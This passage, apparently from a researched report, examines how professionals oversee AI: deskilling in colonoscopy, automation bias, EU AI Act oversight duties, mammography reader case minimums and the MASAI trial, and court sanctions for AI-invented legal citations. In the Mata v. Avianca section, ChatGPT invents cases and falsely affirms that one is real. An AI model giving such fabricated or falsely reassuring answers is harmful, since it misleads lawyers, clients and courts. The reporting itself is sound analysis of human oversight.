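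The Norwegian study could also have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the change in the odds of finding a polyp runs from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. The lower end would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Among the inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning over about two years could have hidden a loss. Three of these seven doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

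A third study tracked 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve in examinations without AI, while those who started with low rates showed no significant change. Only half of the endoscopy rooms had the software, so examinations with and without AI took place in the same period. This set-up is closer to that of the Polish study, which makes the results the more direct challenge to the Polish finding. But Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

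Together, the studies give little support for a lasting loss of skill, but a temporary loss remains possible. None compares doctors randomly assigned to use AI regularly with doctors who never used it, which would be the most useful test.

### Automation bias in reading knee scans

A doctor can keep her unaided skill and still follow a wrong suggestion from AI. In the knee MRI study mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues (2023) had 40 clinicians work with and without AI, in random order. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, they attributed 45.5 per cent of the errors made with AI to automation bias.

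The figure is a share of the errors that remained with AI. Accuracy in the study rose from about 87 per cent without AI to about 96 per cent with it, which cut errors from roughly 128 per thousand diagnoses to 36. Automation bias caused about 16 of those 36, so the AI prevented many more errors than it caused. As such software improves and other errors become rarer, the share due to automation bias could rise even while the total number of errors falls.

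But those 16 errors are the ones that clinicians are expected to catch under a review mandate. The study also measured performance only once, so it can't show whether the same clinicians would still reach 87 per cent without AI after using it for several years. A hospital would need evidence of performance both with and without AI, since the results of an approval study with AI might be excellent even while unaided skill declined.

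### The power to limit the AI Act for devices

The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets the European Commission reduce the overlap with device law before the high-risk duties start to apply to many medical devices in August 2028. The Commission can limit how Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 apply to certain products if the legislation covering those products protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the requirement being limited, and if the change does not lower the Act's overall level of protection. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027.

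Article 14, which requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, is within this range. Manufacturers can reasonably argue that device law already requires them to address use errors, and that documenting the same safeguards twice costs money without helping patients. But the Medical Device Regulation does not expressly require that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias and override an output. The Commission would have to explain how general duties on use errors protect patients equally well.

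Article 26 is not among the articles the Commission can limit. Even if it limits Article 14 for polyp software, a hospital that uses the software as a high-risk system will still have to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence. That person might then have to oversee a product whose manufacturer no longer has to meet all the design requirements that help with oversight.

A wider revision of EU device law could remove the hospital's duty as well. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists the product laws that the Act works alongside. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them. The proposal is still pending. If it becomes law without a replacement duty, hospitals would no longer have to assign a competent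 overseer for these devices, because the Medical Device Regulation places no similar duty on hospitals.

### A device that works without a clinician's reading

Regulators can also approve a device that does not need a reviewer. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months, without a clinician having to interpret the photographs.

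The manufacturer's main trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Judged against the findings of an expert reading centre, the software detected about 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90 per cent of those without it. This accuracy does not depend on the clinic's doctor being able to read a retinal photograph, so it will not fall if the doctor gets out of practice.

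The software can greatly reduce the demand for specialists. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. At the trial's rates, the software would refer 87 of them and 90 healthy people, so specialists would see 177 patients instead of 1,000. It would miss the other 13 people with the disease, who would be told to come back in a year, and no clinician would look at their photographs in the meantime. Human readers miss cases too, so this result is not necessarily worse than ordinary screening, especially where patients would otherwise wait months for an appointment or never have their eyes examined.

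An autonomous device still relies on experts, but at different points. Specialists have to treat the patients it refers, and skilled readers have to supply the correct answers for its trial and any later check of its accuracy. A few readers can do this for thousands of clinics, provided somebody continues to train them.

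## Mammography law and the reader's required case numbers

In the United States, a physician may read mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, only after reading a set number of them recently. The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 and its regulations define the reader's competence in hours and cases, whereas the EU's AI Act uses only the phrase "necessary competence". According to the FDA's 1997 final rule, on GovInfo, Senate hearings in 1992 had found poorly trained physicians, poor equipment and too few inspections. Congress did not have AI in mind, but where software now marks suspicious areas on the images, a physician who meets these same requirements has to decide whether the software is right.

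### The numbers in the regulation

The rule is 21 CFR 900.12, which the government publishes online as eCFR's *Quality standards*. These are its main requirements for a physician who interprets mammograms:

| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Before reading independently | A state medical licence |
| | Certification in a suitable specialty, or at least three months of formal training in mammography |
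| | 60 hours of education in mammography, at least 15 of them in the previous three years |
| | 240 examinations under direct supervision in the previous six months |
| To stay qualified | 960 examinations in 24 months |
| | 15 education credits in 36 months |
| Before using a new type of mammography | 8 hours of training in it |

Radiology residents can complete the 240 examinations in any six months of their last two years of residency if they become certified at the first opportunity.

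The continuing requirement averages 40 examinations a month, or about two every working day. A physician who falls short may read only under supervision until she has read another 240 examinations or reached 960 for the past 24 months, whichever takes fewer. A physician who has read 800 needs 160 more, while one who has read 500 needs 240 and can then resume with a total of 740. She must do this supervised reading within the six months before she resumes reading alone. A physician who lacks education credits only has to earn the missing credits.

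This is a recent-practice rule, like those for airline pilots. It counts examinations that the physician "interpreted or multi-read", where "multi-read" means that another physician read them too. The personnel rules do not distinguish examinations read with AI from those read without it. A physician could therefore read all 960 with the software's marks already on the screen and stay qualified without searching any image unaided.

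### Annual inspections and an audit with no pass mark

State agencies and the FDA inspect mammography facilities every year and verify their staff records, as the National Academies' *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005) describes. The facility must keep the records, and it can end the 24-month period on the day of the inspection, on the last day of the previous quarter, or on any day in between.

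The regulation also requires each facility to compare its physicians' findings with what later happened to the patients. At least once a year, the facility must calculate three figures for each physician: the share of screening examinations that led to a recall for more images, the number of cancers found per 1,000 women, and the share of women with a positive mammogram who had cancer. One of the facility's interpreting physicians reviews the results and informs the others. The regulation sets no minimum score, and a physician with poor results does not automatically have to stop reading mammograms.

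A pass mark would be hard to apply fairly at American reading volumes, because cancers are rare in screening. If a good reader finds 5 cancers per 1,000 women and a poor one finds 2.5, then over 960 screening examinations the good reader can expect to find about five and the poor one two or three. By chance alone, the good reader would find three or fewer in about 29 per cent of such sets of examinations, and the poor one would find four or more in about 22 per cent. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* calculates that a physician needs to read about 2,770 screening mammograms a year for anyone to be confident that he or she performs adequately. The legal minimum is 480 a year, and the American average is 1,777.

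### When no qualified physician is available

The regulations in the eCFR define an interpreting physician as a licensed physician who meets the requirements for training and recent cases. Software can't fill the role, however accurate it is, and the personnel rules make no exception for a shortage of qualified physicians.

Suppose a rural hospital performs 1,200 mammograms a year. Over 24 months, that is enough for two physicians to read the required 960 each, or for more physicians if they read some of the same examinations. The hospital has two, but one retires and the other falls ill. A third radiologist, who has read 500 mammograms in the past two years, can't take over alone. She must first read 240 under supervision, and the hospital has nobody left to supervise her.

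The hospital can send the images to a qualified physician elsewhere, postpone the appointments or hire a temporary radiologist. The American College of Radiology (ACR) tells facilities that part-time and temporary physicians must meet the same requirements and have their documents on site. The law thus allows a delay rather than an unqualified reading. This protects women from a careless "all clear", but a woman with a tumour may wait longer to hear about it.

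### Evidence on reading volume and accuracy

The number of examinations a reader must interpret each year differs about tenfold between countries. The United States requires the equivalent of 480, Australia 2,000 and England 5,000. Most Canadian provinces use a benchmark of 1,000, up from 480, according to the Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs*. The European Union's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest between 3,500 and 11,000 and rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

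*Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) traced the English figure to expert opinion and tested it against national records. The study covered 759 readers and 6.1 million women screened in England between April 2014 and March 2017. Readers with 2,000 cases a year recalled 5.8 per cent of women, compared with 5.3 per cent for those with 5,000 and 4.5 per cent for those with 10,000. All three groups found about the same number of cancers, 7.6 or 7.7 per 1,000 women, so the busier readers' advantage was in recognising harmless images.

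One measure suggests that readers with higher caseloads also missed fewer cancers. Cancers that the first reader passed and the second reader caught fell from 0.97 per 1,000 women at 2,000 cases a year to 0.46 at 15,000. But according to the paper, this measure depends on who reads with whom and how each centre settles disagreements. The paper also had no data linking individual readers to cancers that both readers missed. Higher volume may not be the cause, since a service may give more cases to readers who are already good at the work.

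Other studies are mixed. A study of 121 radiologists in Norway over about ten years found that sensitivity, the share of cancers a reader detects, rose slightly as annual volume went from 100 to 10,000, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Is there a sweet spot for mammography volume*. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* found no difference between regular readers above and below 5,000 a year. Radiologists who didn't routinely read mammograms raised more false alarms, and readers who got feedback on the women they had referred for more tests raised fewer. These findings support some minimum but give little reason to prefer 5,000 to 3,000.

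The result on false alarms is relevant to reviewing AI because a reader who can't recognise a harmless image will have trouble dismissing the software's false marks. A high case count is weaker evidence that a reader would notice a tumour the software missed.

### Two readers for every image in Europe

European guidelines recommend that two people read each screening mammogram. In England, if only one of them wants to recall the woman, a third reader or a group decides. American rules require only one reader.

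Double reading needs many more readers, and England found some of them outside the medical profession. Radiographers, who take the images, can qualify to read them by completing a university-accredited course. PHE Screening's *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* (2016) credits this policy with giving the programme the capacity for double reading. Radiographers made up 314 of the 759 readers in the English study. They found as many cancers as the doctors did, although the most senior radiographers recalled slightly more women. The American rule excludes radiographers because it requires a medical licence.

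Besides the case minimum, *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* requires doctors who read for England's programme to take part in external quality assurance schemes, whose results are compared with their everyday work each year, and in reviews of cancers that appeared between screenings. Services should monitor reading numbers through regular audits, but the 5,000 minimum is not strictly applied in practice. In the 2021 study, 42 per cent of readers averaged fewer than 5,000 screening cases a year, though some of them may have joined or left during the three years, or read other mammograms that the study didn't count.

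A service that is short of readers can send images to another service. Under *Implementing remote image reading in the NHS breast screening programme*, the second service may help only if all its own readers still reach their minimum number of cases. This condition usually guards against overload, but it would also apply if a service sent away so many images that its own readers had too few left.

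### The MASAI trial

The largest reduction in readers' work shown in a randomised trial comes from MASAI, a Swedish study of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for reading with AI.

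The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but had to read the images before turning on the software's marks. This order resembles the safeguard of recording one's own view first, except that the radiologists already had the software's estimate of risk. The researchers intended this because they wanted radiologists to be more relaxed about low-risk images and more alert with high-risk ones.

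*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the final results, with two more years of follow-up. The results include the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening.

| | Reading with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
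| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found 29 per cent more cancers in the AI group, with 44.2 per cent fewer readings. The trial was designed to show that interval cancers would not rise by more than 20 per cent. They fell by 12 per cent, with a confidence interval from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The method therefore met that standard, but it may not have reduced interval cancers.

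Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years, so most of the extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden for longer than that. Finding them early could save lives, or it could lead to treating some women for tumours that would never have harmed them. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early tumours, which is reassuring.

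The trial also shows how much the radiologists' judgement still mattered. The software flagged 655 examinations as extra high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9 per cent and dismissed about 400 of the software's most serious warnings. If they had recalled all of these women, false alarms could have risen by around half.

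Of the 16 radiologists in MASAI, 11 read more than 5,000 examinations a year, and all but two had more than five years' experience. They rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with AI or without it, so they kept practising without it throughout the trial. MASAI therefore can't show how well they would read after several years of using AI in every session. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study also worked both with and without AI, and their unaided results fell, but nobody has comparable evidence for mammography.

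### Where AI has taken over a reading

Sweden has gone furthest in adopting AI for breast screening. Many of its regions have begun to use it, according to Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Where regions follow the MASAI method, software replaces the second radiologist for more than nine in ten women. In another Swedish study, AI replaced one of the two readers for every image and produced fewer false alarms, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*.

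Germany's large PRAIM study kept double reading and gave the radiologists AI support. They spent 43 per cent less time on reading, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *How's AI working in breast cancer screening in Europe*. This saves nearly as much work as MASAI did, and it doesn't lower any radiologist's case count. However, radiologists may learn less from each case when they read faster.

The UK has not yet replaced a reader with AI. On 23 November 2026, Cambridge University announced the start of EDITH, a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. It will take three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). At least one radiologist will read every image, according to 张's Xinhua report, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026). The health service will change its procedure only if the evidence shows that reading with AI is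 as safe and effective as the current method. Ireland was still exploring the idea in October.

### How the cut affects a 5,000-case minimum

Records from England can be used to estimate how the MASAI method would affect a screening programme that requires a minimum number of readings per reader. In the three years to March 2017, 863 people read the mammograms of 6.4 million women, with two readings for each woman. That is about 4.27 million readings a year, or an average of 4,940 per reader. At most 853 people could have reached the minimum of 5,000 a year.

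A cut of 44.2 per cent would leave about 2.38 million readings. The table shows the largest number of readers who could meet each minimum from screening alone.

| Annual minimum | With double reading | After a 44.2% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 853 | 476 |
| 3,500 | 1,219 | 680 |
| 2,000 | 2,133 | 1,190 |

If all 863 readers stayed, each would average about 2,760 cases a year. That is well below England's minimum and almost exactly the number needed to judge a reader's performance with confidence. Mammograms from women with symptoms could make up part of the gap. *Arbitration guidance*, which covers people who settle disagreements between readers, calls for them to read 5,000 films a year, including 4,000 screening mammograms. The remaining work would be enough for 595 people at 4,000 each.

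A programme could also lower its minimum, and the evidence on case numbers suggests that this would do only modest harm. If reading fewer cases causes the higher recall rates in the English data, a reader who went from 5,000 cases a year to 2,760 would recall about four more women per 1,000. But that estimate comes from readers working without AI, and the right minimum for readers who use it may be different.

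### Relief for radiologists and the loss of practice

The shortage is a good reason to accept the cut. Breast radiologists are scarce in Sweden, according to Lund University, and are also needed for biopsies and for patients with symptoms. They get no useful practice from examinations they have no time to read. In the announcement of MASAI's final results, which AJMC quotes, Gommers said the findings might justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads, which could shorten waiting times.

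Suppose England had only 700 readers for its 4.27 million readings. Each would have to read about 6,100 a year, and some women would probably wait too long for their results. The MASAI method would end the overload by cutting the average reader's caseload to about 3,400, which is 1,600 below the minimum. The programme could give all the reading to 476 of them and move the others to clinics, but it would then have fewer qualified people to call on if the software failed and every image needed two readers again.

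AI also helps with only some shortages. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes EDITH but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Ireland's health service cites a shortage of radiographers, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026). Software that reads images can't position patients at the X-ray machine, but in countries where radiographers also read images, it could free them for that work.

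The loss of practice may be smaller than it appears, because the MASAI method mainly removes second readings of images the software rates as low or medium risk. Few of those contain cancer, so the number of tumours a radiologist sees should fall by less than 44 per cent. But in the English study, the benefit of reading more images was in recognising harmless ones, which are mostly what the method removes.

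Trainees need images too. Under England's guidance, a new consultant is expected to have read more than 5,000 films in training before settling disagreements between readers. If 50 trainees a year each needed 5,000 readings, they would take up about 6 per cent of the programme's readings under double reading and more than 10 per cent after the cut. The cut does not make training impossible, because trainees can read images in addition to the official readers or practise on old images whose outcome is known. But a trainee who serves as a second reader does work the programme needs anyway. Once software does that work, the programme has to pay for the trainee's reading as training, and for a qualified reader's time to supervise it.

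## Lawyers who must verify AI-generated filings

American law requires radiologists who interpret mammograms to have read a minimum number in the past two years, but it has no comparable requirement for lawyers. They pass the bar exam once, and after that the courts rely on general duties to make them check what they file. These duties are much older than generative AI. The best-known case applying them to its use is *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit over a knee injury.

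### The invented cases in Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the claim because he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period. Schwartz had about 30 years' experience, but only in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. So he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of "super search engine".

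Judge Kevin Castel described what followed in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023). Schwartz asked ChatGPT for cases that supported his argument, and it invented them. He was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases. The judge could not find several of them either and ordered LoDuca to file copies. LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. One of them, "Varghese", starts as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint that an airline would not let him board. Schwartz had failed to find the full decision, but ChatGPT had answered yes when he asked whether the case was real.

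Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, partly because they stood by the cases until late May, after the first warning. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

### The duties behind the sanction

Castel based the sanction on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, anyone who signs a court paper certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law, to the best of their knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. LoDuca broke the rule because he made no inquiry, although he knew that Schwartz had no background in federal law.

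Two professional duties also apply, though they differ slightly between states. A lawyer must be competent, which means having the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the matter reasonably requires. Lawyers with managerial or supervisory responsibility must also make reasonable efforts to ensure that juniors and assistants follow the rules. A lawyer therefore can't pass the blame to a paralegal who used a chatbot. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* includes lawyers who blamed their assistants, IT problems, illness and family emergencies.

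Rule 11 works better against lawyers who make no effort than against those who lack skill. When a judge raises the issue without a request from the other side, as Castel did, the federal appeals court for New York requires proof of bad faith for sanctions. Castel noted that poor and sloppy research would have been merely unreasonable, not in bad faith. A lawyer who honestly misunderstands a real case she has read would probably escape this kind of sanction, even though she misstates the law to the court. Her client could still sue for malpractice, or the bar could discipline her for incompetence, but usually only after the harm is done.

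### How much checking the bar opinions require

The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body, applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own rules for lawyers. Under the opinion, lawyers must reasonably understand what the particular tool can and cannot do. How much they must verify depends on the tool and the task, and Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, points out that the opinion contains no number or test for this. But before filing anything in court, a lawyer must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors.

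The ABA allows less checking for some other work. A lawyer who wants AI summaries of many contracts can check a sample by hand and, if those summaries are accurate, need not read every contract. She may also need to check less if the tool is made for legal work and she has had good experience with it.

Checking a sample is reasonable, but a small sample leaves the error rate uncertain. If a lawyer checks 50 summaries and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be nearly 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, or up to 58 wrong summaries in a set of 1,000 contracts. The National Law Review criticises relying on past experience with a tool because developers constantly change their tools, so last week's results may not apply today. It also notes that the ABA itself calls generative AI a rapidly moving target.

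State bars have taken different positions on the same question:

- Mississippi's bar agrees with the ABA that a lawyer may check a familiar tool less.
- Florida's Ethics Opinion 24-1 (2024) compares the software to a non-lawyer assistant. Lawyers must review its work where they would review a paralegal's, and must verify the accuracy and sufficiency of its research.
- California's practical guidance (2023) has lawyers review all AI output before it goes to court. It adds that competence takes more than finding and removing false results, because the lawyer must also apply her own judgement.

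Florida's comparison is easy to follow but may reassure lawyers too much. A supervisor who doubts a paralegal's research can ask where the case came from, and the paralegal can go and look. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT a similar question, he got another false answer. California's guidance is the most demanding of the three and comes closest to describing the skill a reviewer needs, but it includes no way to measure that skill.

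Lawyers cannot excuse fake citations in a court filing by showing that most of their citations are accurate. In the New York case *LeTennier*, a lawyer whose appeal papers contained 23 fake citations told the judges that 90 per cent of the citations were accurate. The judges imposed a $5,000 sanction for the AI-related misconduct, according to *Beyond the Mirage*, an article from the New York State Bar Association.

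### Whether courts should require a certificate

Some judges want lawyers to confirm in writing that they have checked any AI-drafted text in their filings. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, introduced such an order in May 2023. Lawyers had to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked any AI-drafted text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. Starr reasoned that AI systems invent things, may be biased, and are not bound by a lawyer's oath.

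The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a similar rule that November but dropped it in June 2024 after a public consultation. The court gave little explanation, but it reminded lawyers that existing rules already required them to check their filings and that using AI would be no excuse. Many of the lawyers who responded had made the same argument. In February 2026 the court fined a lawyer $2,500 without a special rule, over AI errors in *Fletcher v. Experian*.

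The best argument for a certificate is that it reminds lawyers, just before they file, that AI makes mistakes. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, suggests that lawyers may not absorb this until every court requires them to declare that they understand it. She also predicts that some will sign the declaration and still file invented cases. LoDuca's conduct supports her prediction, since he had declared under penalty of perjury that his filing was true.

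Lawyers may also not know when they have AI use to disclose, because AI is now part of so much software. Social Science Space reports that even Grammarly, a proofreading tool, has been named in cases of invented content. If nearly every filing carries the same disclosure, a judge can't use it to decide which filings to check.

A certificate about the citations themselves is more useful. One southern US state amended its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A court can also require certificates only from those who have already failed to check. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, imposed a two-year certification duty on one sanctioned firm in *Lnu v. Blanche*. This limits the extra paperwork to filers with a known problem, but it applies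 only after their first false filing.

### Suspensions and bans since 2025

In England, the High Court heard two cases together in *Ayinde* on 23 May 2025 and ruled on 6 June. In the first, a homeless man's claim against a London council cited five authorities that did not exist. A judge had already ordered his barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. The barrister denied using AI. Regan (2025), in *The insider*, noted that nobody had given an accepted explanation of where the cases came from. In the second, a solicitor relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI. Of the 45 authorities cited, 18 did not exist.

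The hearing was held to decide whether to start contempt proceedings, according to *Judgment handed down in “fake cases” judicial review* (2025) by Kingsley Napley, the firm that represented the law centre. The judges decided not to start them but referred the lawyers to their professional regulators. They warned that future cases could lead to contempt proceedings or, at worst, a police investigation. They also wrote that guidance alone was not enough and that heads of chambers and managing partners had to take practical measures.

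Seven weeks later, Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, went further in *Johnson v. Dunn*. Lawyers from Butler Snow, a large firm, had filed two motions with invented citations while defending the state's prison system. The firm had AI policies and had warned its staff. According to EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* (2025), Manasco thought the fines and public embarrassment in earlier cases were too weak to deter others. She removed three lawyers from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that they also had to send her order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases.

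Manasco did not sanction the firm, because she found that it had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct. Two of the three lawyers were partners and the third was of counsel, a senior position outside the partnership. She cleared the associates, according to Above the Law's *Court Kicks Lawyers Off Case After Finding Fake AI Cases In Filings* (2025). One of the partners had used ChatGPT to add the invented citations while reviewing a colleague's draft.

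The next table lists the main American decisions since then. Most of the figures are from Vaquill, and the last row is from Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

| Decision | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon | December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204 in total |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit | February 2026 | $2,500 |
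| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit | June 2026 | A $2,500 fine per lawyer, and six months' suspension from practising in that court |
| Ohio Supreme Court | November 2026 | Indefinite suspension |

The Ohio lawyer had cited four invented cases and misrepresented seven real ones. When a federal court asked for the four invented cases, she sent 1,395 pages of other decisions. Her suspension was also for neglecting clients and making other false statements, so it is not the normal penalty for a fake citation.

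Other courts have banned lawyers. In September 2026, a UK tribunal banned a foreign lawyer who had repeatedly failed to verify AI-assisted submissions (Dino, 2026, *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*). In November, the European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer over a submission full of errors (So, 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*).

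Fines have not risen steadily. In US cases where a lawyer had to pay, the median is $3,000, less than the penalty in *Mata*. The tougher courts have relied on suspension, removal and publicity, which threaten a lawyer's future work. Judges often reduce the penalty for lawyers who admit the problem at once. That is sensible, but it makes the size of a sanction depend on the lawyer's honesty as well as on how badly they checked the filing.

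### The count in Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a public list of court decisions about material that AI invented. It contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American. Vaquill downloaded the list and counted 587 American entries that involved a lawyer, with 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

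The rise is too steep to dismiss, but it does not measure how often lawyers fail to check. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so the failure rate can't be calculated. More lawyers may be using AI, and judges and opponents have learned to look for fakes, which would also raise the count. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the list does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court. It leaves out false citations that nobody notices. Some entries concern AI use that a party alleged but no one confirmed, and many ended in a warning. Only 116 of the 587 lawyer entries record a professional sanction.

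The list also depends on how much time Charlotin, its compiler, can give it. By December 2025 he was adding five or six cases a day, and he told Bloomberg Government that it was starting to feel like too much (*AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). If the list grows more slowly in future, lawyers may be checking better or he may have less time. A separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

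### Real cases that do not support the argument

Checking that a case exists is clerical work that software, or anyone with access to a free database, can do. Judging whether the case supports the argument requires someone to read it, understand what the court decided, and know whether a later court has overruled it. The lawyers in *Mata* failed at both. They cited invented cases, and Castel found that all but two of the real cases they cited did not support the point they were cited for at all.

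Schwartz's question about bankruptcy shows how much knowledge the second task takes. A good reviewer would have to know, or find out, that courts generally read the Montreal Convention as setting a uniform deadline across the countries that signed it. A genuine bankruptcy case about an ordinary American deadline could therefore be useless to Mata, and a reviewer couldn't tell this from the citation.

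Suppose a lawyer who charges $300 an hour has a brief that cites 30 cases. At two minutes per case, she would need an hour to confirm that they all exist. At 20 minutes per case, she would need ten hours to read them properly, which would cost her client $3,000, the same as the median sum that sanctioned lawyers had to pay. Confirming that the cases exist removes nearly all the risk of an embarrassing headline. Reading them protects the client and the court, but it is much easier to skip because a weak argument rarely leads to a sanction.

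Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) describes a growing number of polished filings in which every case is real but no lawyer appears to have thought about the argument. Requiring lawyers to certify that every case exists would not prevent such filings. The article does not give a count, and lawyers wrote thoughtless briefs long before AI.

Research tools that search a real case database may shift the problem in the same direction, since they should invent fewer cases but can still describe real ones wrongly. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found errors in 17 to 33 per cent of answers from such tools. Those tests used earlier versions, and newer ones may do much better. However, in April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, was still dealing with errors in a brief by a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a product made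 for legal work.

Lawyers also need to check the facts of a case. In September 2026 New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over police testimony that ChatGPT had invented in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Catching this error required someone who knew the trial record, because a database of court decisions would not have exposed it.

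A licence is weak evidence that a lawyer can do any of this in a particular field. It shows that the lawyer once passed a general exam. Schwartz's licence let him take a case involving a treaty he had never worked with. Most US states also require continuing education, but they generally count hours rather than test what lawyers learned. Courts sometimes judge a lawyer's competence directly. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) reports that one court ordered an Alabama lawyer to pay more than $55,000 in fees for AI fabrications and recommended that the state bar find him incompetent to practise.

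### Small firms and people without lawyers

In litigation, the opposing lawyer often acts as a second reviewer. Avianca's lawyers, who had every reason to look, found the invented cases in two weeks. Hospitals and hiring departments lack this check, because nobody there is paid to prove the reviewer wrong. The check fails if the opponent has no lawyer or if both sides rely on AI. In June 2026 a US judge removed lawyers from a case after finding that both sides had used AI to argue it (Amir, 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*). Even when the check works, the client suffers, because the lawyer has lost credibility by the time the opponent finds the errors.

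A second reader inside the firm would catch errors earlier, but many firms don't have one. Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases from the Charlotin database, which involved lawyers from 129 firms and government offices. Half were lawyers working alone, and another 40 per cent were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Most American law firms are small, so these figures don't prove that small firms are more careless. But small firms do have less help and cheaper research tools, as Schwartz did.

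Having more lawyers on a case helps only if one of them checks the citations. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer used AI to write an outline and sent it to another large firm, which turned it into a brief. The AI's invented citations stayed in the brief, and the firms had to pay $31,100, according to Plaintiff Magazine's *AI in the courts*. Each firm could have assumed that the other had checked them. In a Delaware case from November 2026, the local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute. The judge found that he had broken the rules too but fined only his two colleagues, $3,000 each, as Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports.

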